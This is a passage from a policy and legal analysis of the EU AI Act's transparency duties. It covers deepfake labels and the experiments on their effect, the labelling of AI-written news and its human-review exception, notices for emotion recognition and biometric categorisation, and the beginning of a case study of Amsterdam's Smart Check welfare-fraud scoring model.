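The Act assumes that people who know a video is fake can disregard it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret, in which a fictional local official called John Carter admitted taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Before the video, some participants read a warning that it had been "identified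 and flagged as a deepfake". In the first two experiments, a control group saw a version with background noise covering the incriminating words.

The table shows how many participants thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Deepfake without warning | Deepfake with specific warning | Control video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe, 175 people | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
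| 2: bribe, 275 people | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3: eating meat, 223 people | 87.5% | 56.0% | Not tested |

The warning helped, removing about half of the gap between the deepfake and the control video in the second experiment. But warned participants still rated Carter guiltier than the control group did. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), their average rating in the first experiment was 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. That is a standardised difference of 0.96, which psychologists usually call large. In the second experiment it was 0.60, but the warned group had only 34 people, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

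Even among participants in the first experiment who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, 53.8% relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty, so disbelief in the warning does not explain the video's influence. Warned participants also thought him less suitable for public office than the control group did, with a standardised difference of 1.02. A candidate has more reason to worry about this result than about the one on guilt.

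The experiments may exaggerate the problem. Carter does not exist, and participants knew almost nothing about him except what the video contained. Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that some participants answered as if they were judging a fictional character. Voters know more about a real candidate, who can also deny the story. On the other hand, participants read a full sentence about this particular video, followed by an explanation of what deepfakes are, and the letters "AI" in a corner of the video could easily have less effect.

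Other research also suggests that a damaged reputation is hard to repair. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks failed to undo the emotional damage that deepfakes had done to politicians, and media literacy warnings had almost no effect. Attacking the credibility of the person speaking in the video does not seem to help either. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a fake witness accused someone of a crime, and giving viewers further reasons to doubt the witness did not make the deepfake warning more effective.

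*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) is more encouraging about corrections. Homemade deepfakes gave some of its 443 participants false memories of political scandals that never happened, and in some cases lowered their stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers explained the deception afterwards and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. An "AI" label gives people much less information than that explanation did. The study also found that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text, so a rule that covers only video leaves text as an equally effective way to spread the same lie.

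### Side effects on other videos

A warning can also make people doubt genuine footage. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on a real video of Carter's confession, participants leaned towards thinking it was fake. A general reminder that deepfakes exist did not change whether people thought the video was fake, but it did make them less sure of Carter's guilt even when the video was real, with the average falling from 2.18 to 1.49. A politician really filmed taking a bribe could exploit such doubts by calling the recording a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings, and against labelling a video without being certain it is fake.

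Labelling could also have the opposite side effect. Viewers who get used to seeing labels on deepfakes may take a missing label as a sign that a video is real, which would make fakes from people who ignore the duty look more trustworthy. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments cannot show whether this happens, since each participant watched only one video. But the conditions for it exist, because private users need not label their deepfakes, foreign operations won't, and platforms in Ireland took no action on half of the AI content that researchers reported to them.

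### Which arguments for labels hold up

These experiments indicate that a labelled deepfake can still do harm, because many people still rely on a video they know is fake, at least when it makes someone look bad. If a deepfake of a candidate confessing to a crime appears the night before an election, the candidate needs the video taken down and a correction that people see, and a label is a poor substitute for either.

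The argument for labels as a partial protection is much stronger. A few letters on the screen are worth adding to cut the share of people who believe a false confession from almost nine in ten to about half. Labels probably help more when a claim is easy to check. Every news site reports whether a candidate has quit, and Scannell found out in a few minutes. A label would have given less suspicious viewers a reason to check too, and they would have seen it with the video, about 12 hours before Meta removed it.

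The duty also makes enforcement easier during a campaign. To act against an agency's unlabelled deepfake, an authority has to show that the agency used AI, that the result meets the definition and that the label was missing. It does not have to prove that the agency meant to deceive anyone or decide which side of a political argument is right. The duty is therefore useful against parties, agencies and paid influencers, who can be identified and fined. Irish voters would still have depended on Meta, YouTube and X for protection against whoever was behind "RTÉ News AI".

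## An AI-written article on a matter of public interest

A town council votes to study the cost of repairing the public swimming pool. A local newspaper reporter writes an article about the vote, and an AI tool writes a three-sentence summary that appears above it on the newspaper's website. Nobody checks the summary. The European Commission's Guidelines use a nearly identical case as their first example of text that needs a label.

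Under the second subparagraph of Article 50(4), deployers who publish AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. Even an accurate summary needs this label, whereas a deepfake needs one only if it would falsely appear authentic. A newspaper does not need to label the summary if a human reviews it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

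### Which texts the duty covers

A text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. Newspaper articles behind a paywall are therefore published, but a notice on a company's internal network is not. A text informs the public if it is meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, so opinion columns can be covered as well as news.

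A matter of public interest is one that is relevant to society and merits public debate or scrutiny, even if only locally. The European Commission lists politics and democratic processes, public administration and services, justice and law enforcement, fundamental rights, public security, public health, environmental protection and consumer safety. It also includes any economic, financial, political, scientific or cultural development that may be a relevant subject of public debate.

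The examples in this table come from the Guidelines, which mostly don't give reasons for them. The reasons given here follow from the three tests of publication, purpose and subject.

| AI-generated or AI-altered text | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of an article on a town council decision | Yes | It informs readers about local politics |
| Storm warning on a meteorological institute's social media profile | Yes | It concerns public safety |
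| Investor information on a listed company's website | Yes | It concerns economic developments open to public debate |
| Lifestyle article on how diets affect a disease | Yes | It concerns public health |
| Fantasy novel | No | It does not aim to inform the public |
| Product description | No, unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability | It advertises a product |
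| Chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see | No | Nobody has published it |
| Consultant's advice to a client | No | Nobody has published it |

The text duty would not apply to a chatbot that summarised the pool vote separately for thousands of residents, even if they outnumbered the visitors to the newspaper's website. Those residents should at least know from the chatbot's notice that they are dealing with a machine.

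Before the Guidelines, Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated journalism*, pointed out that "public interest" could depend on how many people an article reaches or on what it is about. A newspaper cannot predict which articles will spread. The European Commission chose the subject as the test, which an editor can at least apply before publication. But its list of subjects is so broad that little news clearly falls outside it. A football report might, unless it covers something like the club's request to the council for a new stadium.

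Under the Code of Practice, a signatory that has to label a text puts the "AI" icon or an equivalent label above it, near the headline or in the publication details at the beginning. The European Commission lets signatories label only the part that AI wrote, so the newspaper could label the summary and leave the reporter's article unlabelled.

### What human review requires

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of a text, and at least checks the facts. The alternative, editorial control, means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it. The local newspaper's editor would have to check the summary against the article or the council's minutes, and be free to drop the summary.

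A spelling check is not enough because it cannot catch factual errors. "The council has voted to repair the pool" is spelled correctly, but the council voted only to study the cost. An editorial policy alone is not enough either, nor is approval by an editor who has barely looked at the text. If a second AI system reviews the article and a human then corrects only the grammar, the article still needs a label.

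The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor approves the text. Suppose the editor corrects and approves the summary, and an AI tool then shortens it for the newspaper's app. The European Commission treats the shortened version as AI-generated or manipulated text, so the newspaper must label it or have someone review it again. A newsroom that uses AI at several stages can avoid a second review by having a person check the text after the last AI edit.

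The second condition is editorial responsibility, which means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. An editor, an editorial board or a publishing company can hold it. A newspaper's publisher normally holds it already, so the review is the harder condition for the press to meet.

The exception also applies outside the press. The meteorological institute can send its storm warning without a label if an official approves it first and the institute takes responsibility. A research centre can do the same for a blog that goes through internal peer review. Providers do not have to mark AI translations, but these still seem to need a label unless a human reviews them, since the Guidelines give a reviewed translation as an example of the exception.

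A separate exception for fighting crime lets the police publish an AI-generated warning about a terrorist threat with neither a label nor a human check, if the law authorises the use. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the rule, because an error in such a warning could do great harm.

### How a newsroom shows that it qualifies

Under the Code, media organisations already subject to editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and steps for reviewing texts. The European Commission does not require them to document each review.

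This makes the exception easier to use than the Guidelines' definition of review suggests. A newspaper whose existing procedure is a quick glance by a night editor could believe that it complies. It would be wrong if the Guidelines' interpretation holds, but an authority would find it difficult to establish afterwards what the editor did. *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that when a media company declares under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act that it exercises human oversight of AI content, it in effect claims the AI Act's exception too, although the standard of review is uncertain.

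The European Commission's Code also misstates the duty to label text. It says signatories have to label a text only if nobody has checked its content and nobody is editorially responsible for publishing it. Read literally, this exempts an unreviewed article that has a responsible publisher, such as the pool summary. Under the Act, which a voluntary code cannot change, a text is exempt only if it has both been reviewed and has a responsible publisher.

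### An accountable person in place of a label

The exception does not depend on how much of the text AI wrote. An editor can check an article written entirely by AI and publish it without a label, but a newspaper that lets AI rewrite two paragraphs of a reporter's article and doesn't check them must disclose the use of AI.

There is a good argument for accepting an editor's check instead of a label. A resident who sees an "AI" label above the pool summary learns that it might be wrong, but has to read the minutes to find out whether it is. An editor can check the minutes once on behalf of all readers. If the summary is still wrong, or defames a councillor, someone is legally responsible for it.

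Accountability works best if readers can find whoever holds editorial responsibility. According to the Guidelines, that person's identity and contact details should be publicly available and easy to find, for example in a website's terms or a newspaper's publication details. The law itself does not appear to require this, according to *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), the Media and Journalism Research Center's plan for a study of how newsrooms apply the rule. The Act's wording supports this reading, since it requires only that someone *holds* responsibility.

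Readers can also learn very little from the presence or absence of a label. A legally required label means nobody adequately checked the text or took responsibility for it, which is a reason to be careful. But some newspapers voluntarily label text they have reviewed, and the Code's drafters explain that a label concerns the origin of content, not its trustworthiness. The Media and Journalism Research Center points out that an article with no label may be written by a human, fall outside the duty or qualify for the exception. An unlabelled article may also break the law.

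Machine-readable marks do not fill the gap. The pool summary is probably too short to need a watermark under the Code, and once an editor has checked it, nothing in the text would show that AI wrote it. Longer texts may carry a watermark even if a person wrote them. Stan (2026) says in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the AI developer Anthropic began watermarking the output of its Claude models worldwide on 2 August 2026, including text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread. A detected watermark means only that Claude may have processed the text, so a reader with a detector could not tell a reporter's proofread article from one that Claude wrote.

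### Readers' right to know and the freedom of the press

Piasecki and colleagues argue that readers should know who or what wrote an article even if an editor has checked it. Some people trust a particular journalist, and some may prefer AI or avoid it. On this view, leaving out the author misleads readers even if the article is accurate. In a survey experiment with 227 people in the Netherlands, 60.3% agreed that they would feel manipulated if nobody had told them that AI instead of a journalist had written their news, while 21.5% disagreed.

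The researchers conclude that the exception goes against readers' interests. Their survey does not quite show this, because the question did not mention editorial review and some respondents may have imagined articles that no human had read. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) gives the conclusion some support, citing evidence that readers also want disclosure when AI produces most of a news item and humans provide some oversight.

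Piasecki and colleagues also ask what the text duty is for. If it is meant to help readers judge quality, a bare label gives them too little information. If it is meant to recognise a moral right to know about AI, there is no obvious reason to exempt reviewed articles. They suggest limiting the exception to articles that a journalist has substantially transformed, not just paraphrased. The European Commission did not adopt this reading, so an editor who checks the pool summary and finds it correct does not have to change the text to qualify for the exception.

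The exception makes more sense if its purpose is to get publishers to check what they publish. But officials have promised the public more. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* quotes a statement about the Code that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they read, a right that Article 50(4) does not give readers of reviewed articles.

Publishers reply that responsibility for the finished article is what counts. EMMA and ENPA (2025), the European associations of magazine and newspaper publishers, called for clear labels on synthetic content but said this should not prevent editorial teams from using AI if a human duly reviews the final product and it falls under legal or editorial responsibility. Discussing deepfakes, broadcasters warned in the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations*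 (2026) that people stop noticing labels that appear everywhere.

Enforcement raises the strongest concern about press freedom. The authorities that supervise Article 50 can fine a newspaper, and a government hostile to the press could use an investigation to find out how a critical article was produced. To limit this danger, the Code states that the commitment on review must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources.

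However, the exception may lead to more interference with the press than a rule that all AI text needs a label. To enforce such a rule, an authority would only need to ask whether the newspaper used AI, whereas under the exception it may also have to ask who read the article, what that person checked and whether they could have stopped publication. Press freedom is therefore a better reason for restraining authorities than for not telling readers that a reviewed text was written by AI.

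### How often newspapers disclose AI text

US evidence suggests that few newspapers disclose AI text unless they have to. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used the AI detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector flagged 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that the author had disclosed AI use in only seven. Of these 200 newspapers, 12 had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that prohibited it and 186 had none.

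The results depend on the detector, and some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes it. False alarms probably explain little of the total, however. The detector flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT's release, or about 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507 news articles, and it flagged roughly 17,000. The detector cannot show what AI did in the articles it classed as mixed, or whether an editor reviewed them.

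The errors in these articles are more worrying than the missing labels. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that the detector had classed as AI-generated and found invented or false claims in 41, compared with five of 100 articles classed as human-written. Typical errors were fabricated quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. AI text was more common in small newspapers, which may also have fewer people to check facts, so AI may not account for the whole difference. Still, a proper review should catch these errors, and a label would not correct them.

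This supports the idea behind the exception but casts doubt on how it will work in practice. The detector flagged 1.7% of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. Local newspapers, which report on town councils and often have few staff, may therefore have the most AI text to review and the least time to review it.

Some editors may not know they are publishing AI text. At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged about 4.5% of opinion articles in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7% of news articles, and guest writers were much more likely than staff to use AI. If a senator in the EU drafted an opinion article with a chatbot, the senator would probably be the deployer, because the newspaper had not decided to use AI. The newspaper's review could still exempt the article from labelling. Stephenson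 Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with journalists, agencies and distributors to make sure someone is responsible for any label that is needed.

### Whether labels make text less persuasive

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

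The AI label made almost no difference to support compared with no label. The estimated effect was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so an effect of more than about two points in either direction is unlikely. There was also no significant difference in how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

This result is harder to dismiss than the similar one for persuasive chatbots, which nearly everyone had already recognised as machines. In this study, only 31% of those who saw no label thought AI had written the message and 39% thought a human had, so the label gave many readers new information. However, the word "expert" may have made the AI sound more reliable than a plain label would. Gallegos and colleagues also chose issues on which few people had firm views, and they ran the survey in July 2024.

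Some other studies do find that labels have an effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. Both findings can be true, because people may rate an argument lower and still change their minds. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) likewise found in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited broader effects.

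These findings mean that a company or campaign group can comply with Article 50(4) by labelling the AI-written arguments it publishes, and lose little influence. The label therefore gives readers little protection, however one-sided the text is.

### What a label costs a newspaper

A newspaper has more to lose, because it depends on readers who trust it enough to come back. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read political and lifestyle articles that ChatGPT had written or lightly edited. Some articles carried no notice, some had a single line about the use of AI, and others had a detailed notice that described what AI had done, stated that human journalists or editors had reviewed the text, and gave an address for reporting errors.

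Only the detailed notice reduced trust and willingness to subscribe. With a one-line notice, both stayed close to their levels without a notice, and readers checked the article's sources more often. This is encouraging for the kind of short label the Code requires, although 40 participants are too few to rule out a modest loss of trust.

Readers trusted the article less even when the detailed notice mentioned human review, which the Act accepts in place of a label. The experiment cannot show whether mentioning the review helped, because the same notice listed everything AI had done. About two-thirds of participants still preferred detailed notices. A publisher who gives readers the information they ask for may therefore lose subscribers, a risk it could avoid by relying on the exception.

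Plain labels can also make readers doubt AI text that a newspaper has checked. *More Human or More AI?* reports that readers are less inclined to believe headlines labelled "AI-generated" because they assume that no human was involved. That assumption will often be close to the truth when the law requires the label, but it is wrong when a newspaper voluntarily labels an article it has reviewed.

The rule thus gives publishers as much reason to claim they have reviewed AI text as to review it. A false claim saves an editor's time and has almost no consequences unless an authority investigates. Readers can do little to expose one, because a complaint under Article 85 needs grounds for suspicion and an unlabelled article rarely gives them any. The Media and Journalism Research Center concludes that outsiders cannot establish whether a newsroom complies, and plans to rely partly on surveys and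 interviews in which newsrooms describe their own practices.

News outlets can tell readers more without putting a long notice on every article. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) reports that readers suggested details they could open on demand, information about an outlet's overall use of AI, and explicit "no AI" labels. The local newspaper could put one line above the pool summary: "AI wrote this summary and an editor checked it." Prajod and colleagues did not test such a short notice, so its effect on trust is unknown. Saying nothing is also risky, because most people in the Dutch survey said they would feel manipulated if nobody told them that AI had written their news.

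## Emotion recognition, one technology in three risk categories

A supermarket chain buys a camera system that infers from people's faces whether they are happy, bored or angry. If the chain uses it on its cashiers, it breaks the AI Act. If it uses it on shoppers, the system is high-risk, and Article 50(3) requires the chain to tell everyone exposed to the system that it is in use. If the software only estimates shoppers' ages, the system is not high-risk, but the chain must still tell them it is in use.

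The duties for chatbots, deepfakes and AI-written text mainly protect people from deception. The European Commission, citing recital 132, gives a different purpose for Article 50(3), which is to let people know when they are exposed to systems that can intrude on their privacy. A shopper who sees a camera on the ceiling probably assumes it is there to catch thieves, not to read her emotions.

### What counts as emotion recognition

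*Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), places the technology within "affective computing", the study of how computers can recognise and interpret human emotions. The Act's definition is broader, covering AI systems for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Such data can include a face, a voice, a way of walking, a heart rate or a typing rhythm, but not the content of what someone types.

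Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions, so a camera that warns a drowsy driver falls outside the definition of emotion recognition. Software that only detects an obvious expression also falls outside it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. If the software also inferred that a newsreader was happy, the broadcaster would be using emotion recognition on its own staff.

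A dispute over the meaning of "biometric data" could narrow these rules. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), biometric data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The Commission reads the AI Act's definition as broader because it omits that condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that recital 14 of the Act calls for the term to be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If a court agreed, a camera that reads moods but cannot tell shoppers apart might escape both the ban and the duty to give notice.

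### Workplaces and schools

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, a supermarket may not use cameras to track its employees' emotions, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. The guidelines also apply the ban to recruitment, probation periods and admissions to educational institutions.

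The Future of Privacy Forum identifies the imbalance of power as the main reason for the ban. A cashier who reads a notice about the camera can hardly refuse to work in front of it. Hungary's data protection authority reasoned similarly in 2022, before the Act existed, when it ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. It found that employees' subordinate position required a separate assessment of their interests.

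The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. Under the Commission's guidelines, therapeutic systems qualify only if they are certified medical devices, and monitoring staff for stress or burnout does not count as a medical reason. Safety means protecting life and health, so the supermarket could not justify the cameras as a way to prevent theft. A system that qualifies is still high-risk, and the employer must tell staff about it.

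The ban also has some uncertain edges:

- It mentions emotions but not intentions. An employer might argue that software predicting from employees' faces who is about to resign is therefore legal. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions too.
- It does not cover emotions inferred from written text. An employer may not infer frustration from how hard or fast an employee types, but the ban does not stop it from analysing the wording of the employee's emails.
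- It does not cover customers, even when they are in someone else's workplace. The Commission allows a shop to analyse them if it tracks no employees and has sufficient safeguards. At a checkout, where cashier and customer face each other, this would take careful camera placement or software that ignores staff.

### Shops, games and call centres

Outside workplaces and schools, Annex III lists emotion recognition as high-risk. The European Commission's draft gives several examples. A games company records players' faces and posture to find out which parts of a game frustrate them. Concert organisers use cameras to look for an aggressive mood so that they can send more security staff to that part of the stadium. A call centre analyses customers' voices and transfers angry callers to a human agent. If the call centre used the same recordings to infer its own agents' emotions, it would break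 the workplace ban.

Until the high-risk requirements take effect in December 2027, players and callers must be told that emotion recognition is being used on them, but the systems do not have to undergo the testing that is supposed to accompany that notice.

The Commission's documents differ slightly on whether a provider can avoid the high-risk label. Under the Guidelines on Article 50, all emotion recognition systems are high-risk unless they are banned, but the draft on classification leaves room for the exemption in Article 6(3). Few systems are likely to qualify, because the exemption never applies to profiling, and judging an individual's emotional state will often count as profiling. A system that did qualify would still need a notice.

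### Sorting visitors by age

An exhibition uses a camera at the door to assign visitors to age groups. This is biometric categorisation, which means placing people in categories based on their biometric data. The definition excludes features that are purely ancillary to another commercial service and technically necessary for it. Article 50(3) covers all biometric categorisation systems, high-risk or not.

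The risk category depends on what the software infers. Sorting people by age or gender is not high-risk under the biometrics heading of Annex III, because Article 9 of the GDPR does not protect those characteristics as sensitive. Inferring health or ethnic origin is high-risk, and Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise individuals to infer their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things.

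| Use of the system | Category | Notice under Article 50(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring whether cashiers are cheerful | Banned | Cannot make the use legal |
| Inferring whether shoppers are satisfied | High-risk | Required |
| Inferring visitors' religion from their faces | Banned | Cannot make the use legal |
| Inferring patients' stage of disease from their walk | High-risk | Required |
| Estimating visitors' ages from their faces | Not high-risk | Required |
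| Detecting that a driver is falling asleep | Not high-risk | Not required |

The distinction between race and ethnic origin looks hard to maintain. The draft treats airport cameras that sort travellers by ethnic origin as high-risk, but software probably could not do this from faces without also inferring race, which is banned.

The Czech tobacconist chain Traficon has scanned customers' faces to target advertising since the summer of 2026, according to *Kamer analyzujících obličeje v Česku přibývá* (Trojánek, 2026), an article for a Czech digital rights group. The group believes the practice may be illegal. If the software sorts customers by age or gender, Traficon has had to inform them since 2 August.

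The same article reports that the music festival Beats for Love now uses facial recognition on visitors to prevent ticket fraud. Article 50(3) does not cover systems that only check identity, so a festival camera used this way does not need a notice under the AI Act, unlike a tobacconist's camera that guesses customers' ages. Data protection law applies to both.

### What the notice must say

The deployer has to tell people that an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating and that they are exposed to it. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, the notice does not have to say why the system is used or mention other purposes for which it processes information. Data protection law does require that information, and the deployer may put everything in one notice.

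The Act does not prescribe the form of the notice. A games company can tell players in a pop-up, before the game starts, that the game records their faces to capture emotions. The exhibition can put a sign at every entrance. The notice can use written text, standard icons or spoken announcements, but it must reach everyone exposed, including children, no later than their first exposure.

The Commission's example of a sign for the exhibition says that the camera captures faces to assign visitors to an age group. This is more useful than the minimum, which is to say only that "biometric categorisation" is taking place. Visitors who read only that may not know which trait is being assessed. Neither sign has to explain what happens to someone the software puts in the wrong group.

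The duty also applies when a deployer analyses recordings later. If a supermarket buys emotion recognition software and wants to run it on last month's footage, it can no longer warn those customers before filming them. The safest course is to analyse only footage recorded after the supermarket put up a notice.

### When the police can stay silent

Like the other duties in Article 50, the duty in Article 50(3) has an exception for fighting crime. The other exceptions require a law that explicitly *authorises* use without disclosure. For this one, the Commission considers it enough that the general rules on police powers *permit* such use, so the police can rely on this exception more easily. But it is narrower in one respect, because it does not mention prosecution.

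The draft's examples of high-risk systems include a police body camera that analyses a person's face, posture and movements to predict whether he is likely to start a fight. If national law permits its use without notice, he may never know why an officer treats him as dangerous. The exception removes only the Article 50(3) duty to inform him. The high-risk requirements will still apply to the camera, as will existing rules on disclosing evidence in criminal proceedings.

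A supermarket looking for shoplifters probably cannot use the exception, since the Commission links it to the powers of public authorities. A state railway that analyses faces for advertisers would still have to tell people, even if the same cameras help the police to find bicycle thieves.

### Cameras at the ticket barrier

British railway stations provide a real example of this mixture of purposes, though the Act does not apply there. In 2022 Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs Britain's rail infrastructure, began a trial of AI cameras to deal with problems such as trespassing, overcrowding and bicycle theft. Some cameras photographed passengers at the ticket barriers. *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions* (Lancefield, 2024) reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch later obtained documents through a freedom of information request. The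 documents described a system that could assess whether someone was happy, sad or angry, and said the results could be used to "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue".

Network Rail denied analysing anyone's emotions. It said it had sent images to Amazon's Rekognition software to record details such as gender and age range, and that this part of the programme had ended. Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) maintains that some of the eight stations in the trial did analyse emotions. The group complained to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator.

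If the trial took place in the EU today, the system would be high-risk if the campaigners' description is correct, and probably not if Network Rail's is. Passengers would have a right to a notice in both cases. This broad coverage is an advantage because a passenger cannot tell from looking at a camera what the software infers.

A notice at the barrier would have done little for a commuter who had to catch the train to work. She could not avoid the camera without avoiding the station, and it might have photographed her before she had read the sign. By contrast, a player who dislikes the pop-up can close the game, and a shopper can often go to another shop. In its discussion of facial identification, the European Commission recognises that informing people about a system does not mean that they are actively involved in its use.

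A notice could still have helped commuters as a group. The documents became public about two years after the trial began. With signs at the barriers, passengers, journalists and regulators could have asked in 2022 what the cameras were for, and Network Rail might have dropped the analysis sooner. But a sign about emotion recognition could also make passengers feel watched when they would never have noticed the camera. The Commission warns that remote facial identification can create a similar feeling, which discourages people from exercising their rights.

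### Whether a face reveals an emotion

Lawmakers had doubts about emotion recognition itself. Recital 44 lists three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The same three appear in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a large review of the psychological evidence by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other researchers. Reliability is limited because angry people often do not scowl. Specificity is lacking because people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Generalisability is limited because researchers know too little about how expressions vary with culture and situation.

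The review did find that people smile when happy or scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. The American privacy group EPIC therefore goes too far when it speaks of a "complete lack of scientific evidence that these systems work" in Biometric Update's *EPIC emotion recognition tech violates EU fundamental rights*. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) is closer to the evidence when it says there is little scientific consensus on their reliability. Newer systems that combine faces with voices and other signals may perform better than those available in 2019, but the Commission's 2026 draft still refers to "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of emotion recognition.

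The Act's definition fits this criticism well. Software can accurately detect a smile by measuring a face. Inferring that the person is happy is more doubtful, and it is this inference that brings a system within the rules. The inference is also hard to test, because a tester needs to know what people really felt. If the test uses photographs that other people have labelled "angry", a high score shows that the software's answers match those labels, which may be wrong.

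### Disclosing an unreliable inference

A sign saying that a shop analyses emotions does not reveal these doubts, and may even suggest that the shop can actually do so. The sign warns shoppers about the intrusion but does not protect them from a wrong result. How much a wrong result matters depends on what the deployer does with it.

Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* reports that the company Zenus told Hilton Hotels that guests at an event had found puppies and ice cream more engaging than the open bar. If that was wrong, Hilton may have planned its next event badly, whereas an error in the call centre affects the caller. If the software misses the anger of callers who express it quietly, they wait longer for a human agent, and a recorded notice at the start of the call will not help them find out why.

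People can protect themselves better from mistakes when they see the result. If a smartwatch reports that its wearer is sad, she can compare this with how she feels and ignore it if it is wrong. The Commission's draft classes such a watch as high-risk even if nobody else sees the data. Callers and shoppers whose emotions a system reads have more reason to worry about mistakes, but Article 50(3) does not require that they receive their results.

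The EU's data protection authorities wanted a much wider ban. In a joint opinion on the proposed Act, quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, they called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and said lawmakers should prohibit it except for specific health or research purposes. Their position is more consistent, since a face is no easier to read in a shop than in an office. But lawmakers had a reason to treat shops and offices differently, because most shoppers can leave and a wrong guess usually does them little harm.

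That reason is much weaker for public authorities. Scientific American reports that organisations are using or testing systems that read feelings and intent to detect threats at border checkpoints. A traveller depends on a border officer's decision at least as much as a cashier depends on a manager's. Yet the workplace ban does not protect the traveller, and nobody has to tell him about the system if the law permits it for preventing crime.

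## A benefit-fraud scoring system under the high-risk regime

Amsterdam built an AI model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that might contain serious errors. The city tested it for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then dropped it. The AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply to such systems until December 2027, but the city voluntarily did much of what they will require. Its experience therefore gives some idea of what the rules can achieve.

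The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam gave them several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the project.

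### What the city built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy. The city wanted Smart Check, a scoring system, to take over the caseworkers' first selection, send fewer people to investigators and find a larger share of real errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

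It also had reason to be careful because a national algorithm for finding fraud in childcare benefits had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of algorithm that lets people see how each factor affects a prediction. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

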